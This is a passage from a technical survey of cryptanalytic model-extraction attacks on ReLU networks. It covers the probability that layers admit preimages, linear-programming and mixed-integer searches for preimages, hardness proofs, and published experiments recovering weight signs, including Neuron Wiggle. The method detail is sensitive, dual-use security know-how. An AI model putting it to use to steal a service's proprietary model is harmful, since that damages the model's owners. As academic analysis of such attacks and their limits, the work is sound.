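leave all the signed vectors in one half-space. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, traces the proof back to Ludwig Schläfli. His 1965 paper made the result known as the function counting theorem, in which the signs sort points into two classes and the theorem counts the sortings that a hyperplane through zero can separate. Wendel's theorem follows because random signs do not change the distribution of symmetric vectors, so $P(N,d) = C(N,d)/2^N$.

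The coin tosses come from the proof. A vector $w$ defines the half-space of all $x$ with $w \cdot x > 0$. The $N$ hyperplanes perpendicular to the given vectors cut the space of possible $w$ into regions, one for each choice of signs that works, so $C(N,d)$ is the number of regions. Now add another hyperplane. It has one dimension fewer, so the old hyperplanes cut it into $C(N, d-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two:

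$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1).$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the closed formula from this recurrence by induction. Dividing by $2^{N+1}$ gives

$$P(N+1, d) = \tfrac{1}{2} P(N, d) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(N, d-1).$$

Adding a vector therefore has the same effect on the probability as a coin toss in which heads reduces the dimension by one. A single vector always lies in some half-space, so the tosses start with the second vector. After $d$ heads, the dimension is zero and the vectors positively span the space.

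### The second layer

When the first layer is onto, a network is sufficiently contractive at layer 2 if and only if the columns of $A_2$ and the bias $b_2$ together positively span $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$. These are $d_1 + 1$ vectors. If the weights and biases are independent, have continuous distributions and are symmetric about zero, the vectors meet Wendel's assumptions. They fail to span when $d_1$ tosses give fewer than $d_2$ heads, so

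$$\Pr[\text{sufficiently contractive at layer 2}] = \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(d_1, \tfrac12) \ge d_2],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, \tfrac12)$ is the number of heads in $n$ fair tosses. Random first-layer weights of this kind make the first layer onto with probability one whenever $d_1 \le d_0$. If $b_2 = 0$, only the $d_1$ columns remain, and $d_1 - 1$ replaces $d_1$ in the formula.

For equal widths, the formula gives the probability that all $d_2$ tosses are heads, which is $2^{-d_2}$. This is easy to check by hand. The matrix $A_2$ is square, and the condition is that every entry of $u = -A_2^{-1} b_2$ is positive. Changing the sign of one column of $A_2$ changes only the sign of the matching entry of $u$, so all $2^{d_2}$ sign patterns of $u$ are equally likely, and only one is all positive. In the earlier two-neuron example with bias $(-1.5, -1.5)$, the solution was $u = (1, 1)$, and each of the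 other three choices of column signs makes at least one entry negative.

| Neurons in layer 1 | Neurons in layer 2 | Probability with random biases | Probability with zero biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 256 | $2^{-256}$ | 0 |

The formula does not depend on the sizes of the weights and biases. If every second-layer bias were a thousand times smaller, the probability would stay the same, but the ball of reachable states around zero would shrink by the same factor. The attacker would then need smaller steps in the preimage test and more precise arithmetic.

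Carlini and colleagues extracted a 10-10-10-1 network and an 80-40-20-1 network, both contractive in the sense that no layer is wider than the one before it. With random weights, the second layer would satisfy the condition in about 0.1% of cases for the 10-10-10-1 network and 56% of cases for the 80-40-20-1 network.

### Why the probability changes near a ratio of two

A certificate of failure is a nonzero vector $y$ with $A_2^\top y \ge 0$ and $b_2 \cdot y \ge 0$. It has $d_2$ unknown entries and must satisfy $d_1 + 1$ inequalities. Widening the second layer adds unknowns and makes a certificate easier to find, while widening the first layer adds inequalities and makes it harder. Cover showed that $2d$ random inequalities of this kind in $d$ unknowns have a solution with probability exactly one half.

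He also described the threshold as a waiting time. Suppose we fix the second layer's width at $d_2$ and add first-layer neurons one at a time, with enough input coordinates to keep the first layer surjective. The number of first-layer neurons needed to make the network sufficiently contractive has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get $d_2$ heads, with mean $2d_2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d_2}$.

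For a second layer of 128 neurons, the mean is 256 and the standard deviation is 16. The probability rises from about 5% with 230 first-layer neurons to about 95% with 283, which correspond to ratios of first-layer to second-layer width of 1.8 and 2.2. For a second layer of 10 neurons, the same rise occurs between 13 and 28 first-layer neurons, or ratios of 1.3 and 2.8. The rise is sharper relative to width in wider layers because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the width. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the rise occurs within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ from a ratio of two.

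In deeper layers, the formula gives an upper bound. Sufficient contraction at layer $j$ still requires the columns of $A_j$ and the bias $b_j$ to positively span $\mathbb{R}^{d_j}$, regardless of the earlier layers, so a random network is sufficiently contractive there with probability at most $\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(d_{j-1}, \tfrac12) \ge d_j]$. In a 40-20-10-10-1 network, the bound is 0.588 at layer 2, where it is exact, and 0.001 at layer 3.

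### The argument from inactive neurons

Canales-Martínez and colleagues have a different reason for their rule of thumb that widths should halve at each layer. About half the neurons are inactive at a typical input, and each inactive neuron leaves the attacker with one fewer direction. They attribute the rule to Carlini and colleagues, who write that half the neurons are negative on average but give no number for how fast the widths should fall.

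The argument from inactive neurons applies to Freeze and SOE, not to preimages, but for random weights it gives the same probability. At any fixed input, each first-layer neuron is active with probability one half, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least $d_2$ active neurons to fully control the second hidden state, which happens with probability $\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(d_1, \tfrac12) \ge d_2]$.

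But the number of active neurons depends on the input as well as the first layer's weights, so an unlucky attacker can try another input. If the first layer is onto, he can choose an input that activates all its neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that SOE therefore works on the first two hidden layers of any network that is not expansive. Whether the second layer is sufficiently contractive depends on $A_2$ and $b_2$, which the attacker cannot change. With 256 neurons in each layer, SOE succeeds at the second layer for almost all random weights, while the preimage condition holds with probability $2^{-256}$.

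The loss of directions also does not repeat at every layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues explain that the second weight matrix usually rotates the remaining directions, so most of them survive the next ReLU. In the random model with layers of 256 neurons, each layer has close to 128 active neurons. The smallest of these counts over four layers sets the degrees of freedom and averages about 120. If the next layer has 64 neurons, the attacker therefore has more directions than he needs at almost any input. The widths need to halve steadily only if he wants typical inputs to suffice at every layer in turn.

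### Inputs that activate every neuron

When all widths are equal, typical inputs are not enough. To use SOE on the whole of layer $L+1$ from a single input, with no signs known in advance, the attacker needs one that activates every neuron in layers 1 to $L$. Let each of these layers have $m$ neurons and let the input have at least $m$ coordinates. With independent, symmetric and continuous weights and biases, such an input exists with probability

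$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(Lm, \tfrac12) \le m].$$

To derive this, remove the ReLUs and consider the affine network

$$g_1 = A_1 x + b_1, \qquad g_i = A_i g_{i-1} + b_i.$$

If every entry of $g_1, \dots, g_L$ is positive at some $x$, the ReLUs change nothing there, so all $Lm$ neurons of the real network are active at $x$. Conversely, if all the neurons are active at $x$, every entry is positive there. So we need to find the probability that some $x$ makes all of these $Lm$ affine functions positive.

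All these functions depend on $x$ only through $g_1$, which can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^m$. Each function is zero on a hyperplane in that space. For almost all weights, the $Lm$ hyperplanes are in general position and cut the space into

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{Lm}{i}$$

regions. This is half of Cover's count for one more hyperplane in one more dimension, because these hyperplanes need not pass through zero. Each region has its own pattern of signs, so this number of patterns occurs out of $2^{Lm}$ conceivable ones.

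We still need to show that the all-positive pattern is as likely to occur as any other. Without ReLUs, negating a neuron's incoming weights, bias, and outgoing weights changes the sign of that neuron's value and leaves all the others alone. Since the random weights are symmetric, the changed network is as likely as the original. Repeating this for other neurons can turn any pattern into any other, so all patterns are equally likely. Dividing the number of regions by $2^{Lm}$ gives the formula.

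The smallest case, $m = 1$ and $L = 2$, can be checked by hand. The first neuron's value $t$ can be any real number, and the second neuron's value is $wt + c$ when $t$ is positive. If $w > 0$, a large $t$ makes both values positive. If $w < 0$ and $c > 0$, a small positive $t$ does. If $w$ and $c$ are both negative, no input works, so the probability that some input works is 3/4. This matches the formula, because the probability of at most one head in two tosses is also 3/4.

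| Layers to activate | Layer that SOE can then attack | Probability, width 10 | Probability, width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.588 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.049 | less than $10^{-20}$ |

With zero biases, all the hyperplanes pass through the same point, and the probability is $\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(Lm - 1, \tfrac12) \le m - 1]$. At width $m = 10$, this is 1, 0.5 and 0.031 for $L = 1$, 2 and 3.

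In equal-width random networks, plain SOE always has an input to work from at the second layer and has one at the third slightly more than half the time. From the fourth layer on, if the layers are wide, it almost never has one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues ran SOE only on the first two hidden layers of their image classifier, but the calculation suggests that the third is also worth trying.

The attacker would have to search for an input that activates every neuron in both layers, because with 10 neurons per layer only about one random input in a million does so. He already knows both layers with their signs, and every condition is a linear inequality, so the search is a linear program. It either finds an input or proves that none exists. A suitable input may still lie far from the origin, or in a region so thin that any step within it is too small for floating-point arithmetic to measure.

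Negating neurons in the same way also gives the probability that an equal-width network is sufficiently contractive at layer $j$. The exact test for such networks requires every entry of $u_1, \dots, u_{j-1}$ to be positive. Negating a neuron in an earlier layer, with its outgoing weights, changes the sign of just one of these entries. There are $(j-1)m$ entries, so the probability is

$$2^{-(j-1)m}.$$

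At the third layer of a network of width 10, this is about one in a million, compared with 0.588 for SOE. At the eighth hidden layer of a random network with the same widths as the image classifier, it is $2^{-1792}$.

### Why trained weights may differ

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) restates Wendel's result for fixed vectors: outside an exceptional set, the number of sign choices that keep zero out of the vectors' convex hull is the same. The columns of $A_2$ may therefore have any lengths and may depend on each other, as long as their signs behave like independent fair coin tosses. Weights that take only a few distinct values can violate the linear independence requirement, but *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* shows that such dependencies change the probability by an amount that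 shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

Training, however, determines the signs of the weights. If most weights in a layer end up with the same sign, the columns cluster in one part of the space and leave small hidden states without preimages. For independent columns that share one distribution, with zero biases, symmetry is the best case for the attacker. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) gives, alongside Wendel's theorem, an upper bound that does not require symmetry, and symmetric distributions attain it.

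Biases that depend on the weights can help the attacker. Let $\mu$ be the first layer's average output over some set of inputs, and suppose that each second-layer bias makes that neuron's average value zero. Then $b_2 = -A_2 \mu$, so $u = \mu$ solves $A_2 u = -b_2$. Every entry of $\mu$ is positive if each first-layer neuron is active on some of those inputs. The network is then sufficiently contractive at layer 2 whenever $A_2$ has rank $d_2$, even at equal widths, where the probability of this would be $2^{-d_2}$ with independent biases. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that subtracts each neuron's average value, produces such biases until training adds a shift.

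Canales-Martínez and colleagues built random test networks with a similar link, choosing each bias so that the neuron was active half the time. This sets the median of each neuron's pre-activation to zero, rather than the mean, so the guarantee does not carry over exactly. Because the biases are not independent, the formulas that assume independence do not describe these networks either.

In their trained classifier, the same researchers found neurons that were inactive on all or almost all inputs. If the first layer is onto, a second-layer neuron with random weights is inactive on every input only if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative, which has probability $2^{-(d_1+1)}$. A single such neuron in a trained second layer rules out preimages for some hidden states near zero, because its value is never positive.

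Local control was also weaker after training. The classifier averaged 68 degrees of freedom after four layers, while the random model predicts about 120. These averages do not show whether some rarer input activates every neuron. To determine that, the attacker has to solve the linear program for the weights he has recovered.

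## Computing a preimage

An attacker who knows which neurons are active at some preimage can find a preimage by solving linear equations and inequalities. Usually the attacker doesn't know this, and the number of possible activation patterns doubles with every neuron whose state is uncertain.

### The backward search

The attacker starts, as before, with a layer output $z \ge 0$ that solves $A_j z + b_j = h$ for the target state $h$ of layer $j$. He then undoes the ReLU of layer $j-1$. A positive entry of $z$ equals the value before the ReLU, while a zero entry may come from any value at or below zero. This puts conditions on the output $y$ of layer $j-2$, which Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, write as

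$$a_i \cdot y + b_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > 0, \qquad a_i \cdot y + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ if } z_i = 0.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of neuron $i$ in layer $j-1$. Together with $y \ge 0$, these conditions form a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The attacker repeats the step until he reaches the network's input, where entries can be negative.

The inequality for zero entries matters. Suppose a second layer has the hidden state

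$$(z_1 + 0.5z_2 - 3,\; 0.5z_1 + z_2 - 1)$$

and must output $(0, 0.25)$. If the attacker assumes that the first value was exactly zero, he gets $z = (3.17, -0.33)$, which no ReLU layer can output. If he tries $-1$ instead, he gets $z = (1.83, 0.33)$. Any value from $-2.375$ to $-0.5$ works, and the linear program finds one because it leaves the value open.

Lei and colleagues point out that the linear program for one layer can have infinitely many solutions, which makes it unclear how to continue to the next layer. In the earlier example where a third-layer neuron adds two second-layer outputs and subtracts 11, a pair of outputs that sums to 11 has a preimage only if its first entry lies between 3.17 and 7.83. The simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programs, returns corner solutions, here $(11, 0)$ or $(0, 11)$, and neither has a preimage.

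The shortest solution here is $(5.5, 5.5)$, which works, but choosing the shortest solution does not always work. For a neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ and target value 1, the shortest solution is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which has a negative entry, even though $(1, 0)$ is a nonnegative solution.

The attacker can avoid these dead ends by solving for several layers at once. In the example, he can look for a $z \ge 0$ that keeps both second-layer values non-negative and makes them add up to 11. Every such $z$ has a preimage, including the corner solution $z = (9.33, 0)$.

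### When one linear program is enough

Suppose the attacker fixes the state of every neuron before layer $j$. An active neuron's output then equals its value, which must be at least zero. An inactive neuron's output is zero, and its value must be at most zero. All these values are affine functions of the input $x$, so these conditions and $f_{1..j}(x) = h$ form one linear program. Solving it either produces a preimage or proves that none exists with those states.

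If the first layer is onto, it can produce any output $z \ge 0$, so there is no need to fix its activation pattern. This leaves no pattern to guess for a hidden state at the second layer, so a single linear program decides whether that state has a preimage.

This works even though the set of preimages may not be convex. Lei and colleagues give an example with the first hidden state $(x_1 + 2x_2,\; 3x_1 + x_2)$ and one second-layer neuron with weights $(1, -1)$. The inputs $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ both give that neuron the value 1, but their midpoint $(0, 2)$ gives it the value 2. The corresponding first-layer outputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(7, 6)$. Their midpoint, $(4, 3)$, gives the neuron the value 1 and has the preimage $(0.4, 1.8)$. The attacker should therefore search among layer outputs, where the conditions are convex, rather than among inputs.

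If the first layer is onto, finding a preimage of a third-layer hidden state requires knowing only the second layer's activation pattern. A 40-20-10-10-1 network has $2^{10}$ such patterns, so solving at most 1,024 linear programs determines whether a preimage exists. A second layer with 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ patterns.

### Searching over activation patterns

An attacker can often rule out many patterns together. He fixes the states of a few neurons and, for each remaining ReLU, requires only that the output be at least zero and at least the input, which is always true of a ReLU. If this weaker linear program has no solution, he can discard every pattern with those fixed states. Otherwise he fixes another neuron, first as active and then as inactive, and solves the program again for each case. This is called branching, and in the worst case it still visits every pattern.

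Katz and colleagues developed a solver along these lines in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove properties of neural networks, and tested it on a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The solver extends the simplex method. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, it temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and branches on only some neurons, in many cases on none.

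Another option is mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding. For a neuron with value $u$ and output $y$, it requires

$$u = y - s, \quad y, s \ge 0, \quad y \le M^+(1 - b), \quad s \le M^- b, \quad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $b = 0$, then $s = 0$ and the neuron outputs $y = u$. If $b = 1$, then $y = 0$ and $u = -s$ cannot be positive. The constants $M^+$ and $M^-$ must be large enough that $u$ always lies between $-M^-$ and $M^+$. In general, such constants exist only when the inputs are bounded.

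An attacker with unrestricted inputs could limit the search to, for example, inputs between $-1000$ and $1000$ and calculate the constants from those bounds. If the solver then proves that no solution exists, a preimage may still exist outside this range.

### What the hardness results prove

These methods take exponential time in the worst case, and several theorems suggest that this is unavoidable. The table gives the exact problem each theorem covers. The complement of a coNP-complete problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm is as unlikely for coNP-complete problems as for NP-complete ones.

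| Question | Networks covered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give an allowed output? | any depth, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| The same | one hidden layer, one output, each input between 0 and 1 | NP-hard | Sälzer and Lange |
| Does a given output have a preimage? | two layers, each input $+1$ or $-1$ | NP-complete | Lei and colleagues |
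| The same | four layers, real inputs, two outputs | NP-complete | Lei and colleagues |
| Do different inputs always give different outputs? | one ReLU layer | coNP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
| Is the network onto? | two layers, one output with no ReLU after it | NP-complete | Froese and colleagues |

Katz and colleagues claimed the first result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and checked it, without showing that the input could be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and solve the resulting linear program. If that program has a solution, it has one of polynomial length. To show NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues used a small network meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts 0.5.

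Sälzer and Lange's proof for one hidden layer starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Let $L_k(x)$ be the sum of the three terms in clause $k$, with $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. The network computes

$$\sum_i |x_i - \tfrac12| \;-\; \sum_k \sigma(1 - L_k(x)),$$

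where two ReLUs produce each absolute value. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most $n/2$ and reaches it only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every clause holds. The output $n/2$ therefore has a preimage exactly when the formula has a solution.

*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) strengthens the result for real inputs by showing that exact inversion takes time exponential in the number of inputs, assuming that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), deciding whether a deep network is onto is NP-hard even with two inputs, although it takes polynomial time with one.

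The attacker can use any preimage, so the result on whether different inputs always give different outputs matters less here. In fact, an onto first layer always maps many inputs to zero, namely all those that make every neuron in it inactive.

Lei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can recover a network's input from its output in polynomial time, with high probability, if the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and every layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before it. About half the neurons in each layer are active, which gives enough equations to determine the layer's input. But the theorem assumes that the output has a preimage. In the sign test, the attacker changes one entry of a hidden state, and in a network that widens like this, the new state generally has no preimage.

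### Hard cases in which every layer is onto

In the one-hidden-layer proof, the first layer is not onto, because the two neurons that produce an absolute value have opposite weights. If every affine map is onto and no layer is wider than the one before it, preimages are easy to find at the second layer, but the problem is still hard at the third. The hardness result uses a variation on Sälzer and Lange's network that is derived here, not taken from a published proof.

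Let the first layer return its inputs, so its output can be any non-negative vector. Call the entries of this output $x_i$, $s_i$, $t_i$ and $w_i$ for each of the $n$ variables, and $v_k$ for each of the $m$ clauses. The second layer has the values

$$p_i = x_i - \tfrac12 - s_i, \quad q_i = \tfrac12 - x_i - t_i, \quad r_i = x_i - 1 + w_i, \quad c_k = 1 - L_k(x) + v_k.$$

Each of these neurons has one input that no other neuron uses, so the second affine map is onto. The third layer has a single neuron:

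$$h = m\sum_i \big[\sigma(p_i) + \sigma(q_i) - 2\sigma(r_i)\big] - \sum_k \sigma(c_k) - \frac{mn}{2} + \frac12.$$

The extra entries $s_i, t_i, w_i$ and $v_k$ can only lower $h$, so its maximum occurs when they are all zero. Each bracket then equals $\tfrac12$ minus the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding $x_i$ to the nearer value raises the first sum by $m$ times that distance, while each of the $m$ clauses lowers $h$ by at most that distance. So $h$ reaches its maximum at some assignment of zeros and ones to the $x_i$, and this maximum is $\tfrac12$ minus the smallest possible number of unsatisfied clauses.

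Increasing one $x_i$ enough also makes $h$ as negative as desired, and since $h$ is continuous, it takes every value up to its maximum. If the formula has a solution, $h$ takes every value up to $\tfrac12$, and the network is sufficiently contractive at layer 3. If it has no solution, $h$ never exceeds $-\tfrac12$, so zero has no preimage. Deciding whether a network is sufficiently contractive at layer 3 is therefore NP-hard, even when every affine map is onto and the widths never increase.

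This result concerns the worst case. The earlier test for networks of equal width still runs in polynomial time, and trained networks with decreasing widths may also be much easier than the networks in this construction.

### Approximating preimages for verification

Researchers in neural network verification want to know which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, such as all the safe ones. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates this set of inputs with non-overlapping polytopes, regions with flat sides, inside a bounded part of the input space. An inner approximation contains only inputs in the set, while an outer approximation contains all of them and possibly others.

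*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) explains how to approximate a preimage from the inside. The method uses linear bounds on the network to produce one polytope and adjusts the bounds to increase the polytope's volume. It then splits the input region into smaller parts, where the bounds are more accurate. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) focuses on ReLU networks, but its method also works for other activation functions that have linear bounds.

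For extraction, the target is usually a single hidden state. Its preimages generally have no volume when the layer has full rank, because they satisfy exact equations, so an inside approximation designed to cover volume has none to cover. The attacker can instead target a small box around the hidden state. An inside approximation then gives him an input whose hidden state is close to the target, and he can try to correct the remaining difference by solving linear equations within that region. If an outside approximation for a box around zero is empty, no input in the bounded region reaches any state in the box, whereas a failed search for zero gives no information about nearby states.

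### Testing the condition without queries

Carlini and colleagues write that it is "simple to test" whether a network is sufficiently contractive by looking for a preimage on the recovered copy. What the attacker can prove this way depends on how he searches and what he finds.

As shown earlier, a preimage $x_0$ of zero proves that the network reaches a whole ball around zero if no earlier neuron is critical at $x_0$ and $B = A_j\Gamma$ has rank $d_j$. The attacker can also calculate a radius for this ball. Let $v_k$ be the value of an earlier neuron $k$ at $x_0$, and let $g_k$ be the row of numbers that gives its response to small input changes. To reach a state $h$, he adds $B^+h$ to $x_0$, which changes the neuron's value by $g_k B^+ h$. No neuron switches as long as

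$$\|h\| < \min_k \frac{|v_k|}{\|g_k B^+\|},$$

where neurons with $g_k B^+ = 0$ impose no limit.

In the earlier three-layer example with third-layer bias $(-2, -2)$, the preimage of zero is $(2.33, 2.33)$. The first-layer neurons have the value 2.33, which allows a radius of 1.57, and the second-layer neurons have the value 2, which allows a radius of 2. The formula gives the smaller radius, 1.57. If zero has many preimages, the attacker can use the linear program for a fixed pattern to look for one that keeps all the values in earlier layers as far from zero as possible.

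The preimages he computes for the sign test can also prove that the network reaches every hidden state in a ball around zero. Suppose he finds preimages of $\delta e_i$ and $-\delta e_i$ for every neuron in the layer, all with the same activation pattern in the earlier layers. The inputs with this pattern form a convex set on which the network is affine, so it also reaches every weighted average of those states. These averages include a ball of radius $\delta/\sqrt{d_j}$ around zero, which is $\delta/4$ for a layer of 16 neurons. At the second layer, the patterns may differ if the first layer is onto, because the reachable hidden states then form a convex set. In deeper layers, preimages with different patterns don't show whether the states between them are reachable.

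A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Branching or mixed-integer programming can rule out every activation pattern, at least within a bounded input range. But if the search used a heuristic such as gradient descent, which improves an input by small steps, a preimage may still exist.

Lei and colleagues tested gradient descent on random networks with 250 neurons in the first layer and 600 in the second. They generated each target from a known input, so a preimage always existed. Gradient descent always found one when the network had few input neurons, but failed in every run with 60 or more. Linear programming, applied one layer at a time, succeeded in every run with up to 109 input neurons. These networks widen from layer to layer, unlike those in a preimage attack, but the results show that a heuristic can fail every time even when a solution exists.

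In their attack on networks of unknown architecture, Shen and colleagues use the preimage test only when no layer is wider than the one before it, and they assume that the preimages exist.

### Practical limits

A real service may reject inputs outside a certain range, such as pixel values below 0 or above 1. The attacker can add these limits to a linear program as two inequalities per input coordinate. But the first layer is then no longer onto, because a bounded set of inputs can produce only a bounded set of hidden states. The attacker therefore has to consider the first layer's activation pattern too, and a single linear program may no longer be enough at the second layer.

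The limits can also remove preimages. In the two-layer example with bias $(-1.5, -1.5)$, the preimage of zero is $(1, 1)$. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, this point is a corner of the allowed square. The state $(0.1, -0.1)$ would need the input $(1.2, 0.8)$, which is outside the square, so the network is no longer sufficiently contractive at layer 2. But the limits also provide the constants for mixed-integer programming. For a first-layer neuron with weights $(2, -6, 4)$ and bias 1, inputs between 0 and 1 keep the value between $-5$ and 7.

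If the inputs are unbounded, a preimage may be very large. If two first-layer neurons have the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.001)$ and no biases, the hidden state $(0.1, -0.1)$ has the single preimage $(200.1, -200)$. In 64-bit arithmetic, a coordinate of about $10^8$ has a rounding error of about $10^{-8}$. When there are several preimages, the attacker can use the linear program to find the one whose largest coordinate is smallest. Sälzer and Lange prove that the number of digits in some solution is polynomial in the size of the problem, but such a solution can still be far too large for ordinary arithmetic.

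Finally, small errors in the attacker's copy can make an earlier neuron active when its value should be just below zero. Preimages that keep earlier neurons well away from zero are less sensitive to these errors. Corner solutions are a poor choice because they often leave several neurons exactly at zero.

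## Experiments on attacks that read the raw output

When preimages don't exist or are too hard to compute, an attacker who can read the raw output can still recover the signs by trying every combination or by using whatever local control he has over a layer. Researchers first tested such attacks in 2020 on networks with up to three hidden layers, and have since extracted narrow networks with eight.

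### The 2020 experiments

Carlini and colleagues extracted six fully connected networks. In the table, the output error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the original's on inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. The weight error is the largest difference between a true weight and its recovered value.

| Network | Shape | Queries | Output error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
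| 784-32-1 | contractive | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ | $2^{-30.2}$ |
| 784-128-1 | contractive | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ | $2^{-29.4}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | contractive | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-38.0}$ | $2^{-36}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | expansive | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ | $2^{-37}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | contractive | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ | $2^{-27.1}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | contractive | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ | $2^{-39.7}$ |

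An earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding failed on the 10-20-20-1 network in ten attempts. It succeeded on the 10-10-10-1 network but used $2^{22}$ queries, 64 times as many as the new attack.

Carlini and colleagues' table of results does not give the sign method used in each run, but the layer widths limit the possibilities. Both hidden layers of the 10-20-20-1 network are wider than its input, so neither layer can have preimages for all small hidden states. In the other five networks, every first-layer hidden state has a preimage if the weight matrix has full rank. The later layers of the contractive networks are harder to classify. With random weights, the second layer of a 10-10-10-1 network would almost never be sufficiently contractive, but an attacker can quickly try all 1,024 of its sign patterns. The successful extractions are therefore not evidence that these networks were sufficiently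 contractive beyond the first layer.

### Trying every combination of signs

The fallback for a layer without usable preimages is exhaustive search, in which the attacker tests all $2^{d_j}$ sign assignments.

At the last hidden layer, the attacker can test an assignment by solving linear equations. If the assignment is right, the network's output is the same affine function of the layer's output at every input. He computes the layer output implied by the assignment for more than $d_j + 1$ inputs and tries to solve for the $d_j$ outgoing weights and the final bias. If the assignment is wrong, these equations normally have no solution. At an earlier layer, he discovers a wrong assignment when he fails to recover the next layer's signatures.

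The search needs only a polynomial number of queries, so computing time is its main limit. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) give timings for the second layer of networks with two hidden layers of equal size. With 20 neurons per layer, the search took just over three minutes. They put the time at about 36 hours for 25 neurons and about two months for 30. In the 2020 experiments, no layer after the first had more than 20 neurons.

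### Signs in a trained image classifier

Canales-Martínez and colleagues wanted to avoid this search. Their image classifier had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 weights and biases. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 52% of the test images correctly, which is typical of fully connected ReLU networks.

The experiment tested only sign recovery. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's signature and fully knew all earlier layers when attacking the next one.

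They measured the attacker's local control by calculating the rank of the map from the input to each layer's output at 10,000 random inputs. The preprint of their paper gives an average rank of 127 after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third, and about 68 from the fourth to the eighth. The attacker needs a rank of 256 to solve for all the signs of a layer with SOE alone.

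SOE still recovered all 256 signs in both of the first two layers, with 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. Layer 2 is as wide as layer 1, but the attacker can choose an input that activates every first-layer neuron, which gives him all 256 directions instead of the 127 at a typical input. From layer 3 on, the researchers used a different method.

The successful runs imply that $A_1$ and $A_2$ both have rank 256, because solving for 256 unknowns takes 256 independent equations. The network is therefore sufficiently contractive at layer 1. For the same to hold at layer 2, every entry of $-A_2^{-1}b_2$ must also be positive, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not test. They also did not check whether all small hidden states have preimages in any deeper layer.

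### Neuron Wiggle

From the third layer on, the attacker cannot keep the values of all the other neurons fixed, so Neuron Wiggle changes the target neuron's value as much as possible and lets the others change a little.

Let $\hat a_m$ be the attacker's row for neuron $m$, and let $x^*$ be a critical point of that neuron. He projects $\hat a_m$ onto the space of control at $x^*$ and scales it down to a short vector $\delta$, which moves neuron $m$ the furthest of all the changes of that length he can make to the layer's input. He doesn't need the neuron's sign, because negating $\hat a_m$ only reverses $\delta$. He then finds an input change $\Delta$ with $\Gamma\Delta = \delta$ and queries the network at $x^*$, $x^* + \Delta$ and $x^* - \Delta$.

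On one side of $x^*$ the target neuron is active, and on the other it is inactive. If the attacker's row has the right sign, adding $\Delta$ activates the neuron, and the output changes are

$$f(x^* + \Delta) - f(x^*) = S + N, \qquad f(x^* - \Delta) - f(x^*) = -N.$$

Here $S$ is the effect of the target neuron and $N$ is the combined effect of the other active neurons in its layer. If the row has the wrong sign, $S$ appears in the change for $x^* - \Delta$ instead. The attacker cannot measure $S$ and $N$ separately, so he assumes the target neuron is active on the side where the output changes more.

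Suppose $S = 1$. If $N = 0.4$, the changes have sizes 1.4 and 0.4, and he decides correctly. If $N = -0.4$, the sizes are 0.6 and 0.4, and he still decides correctly. If $N = -0.7$, they are 0.3 and 0.7, and he picks the wrong side. In general, he is wrong when $N$ has the opposite sign to $S$ and is more than half its size.

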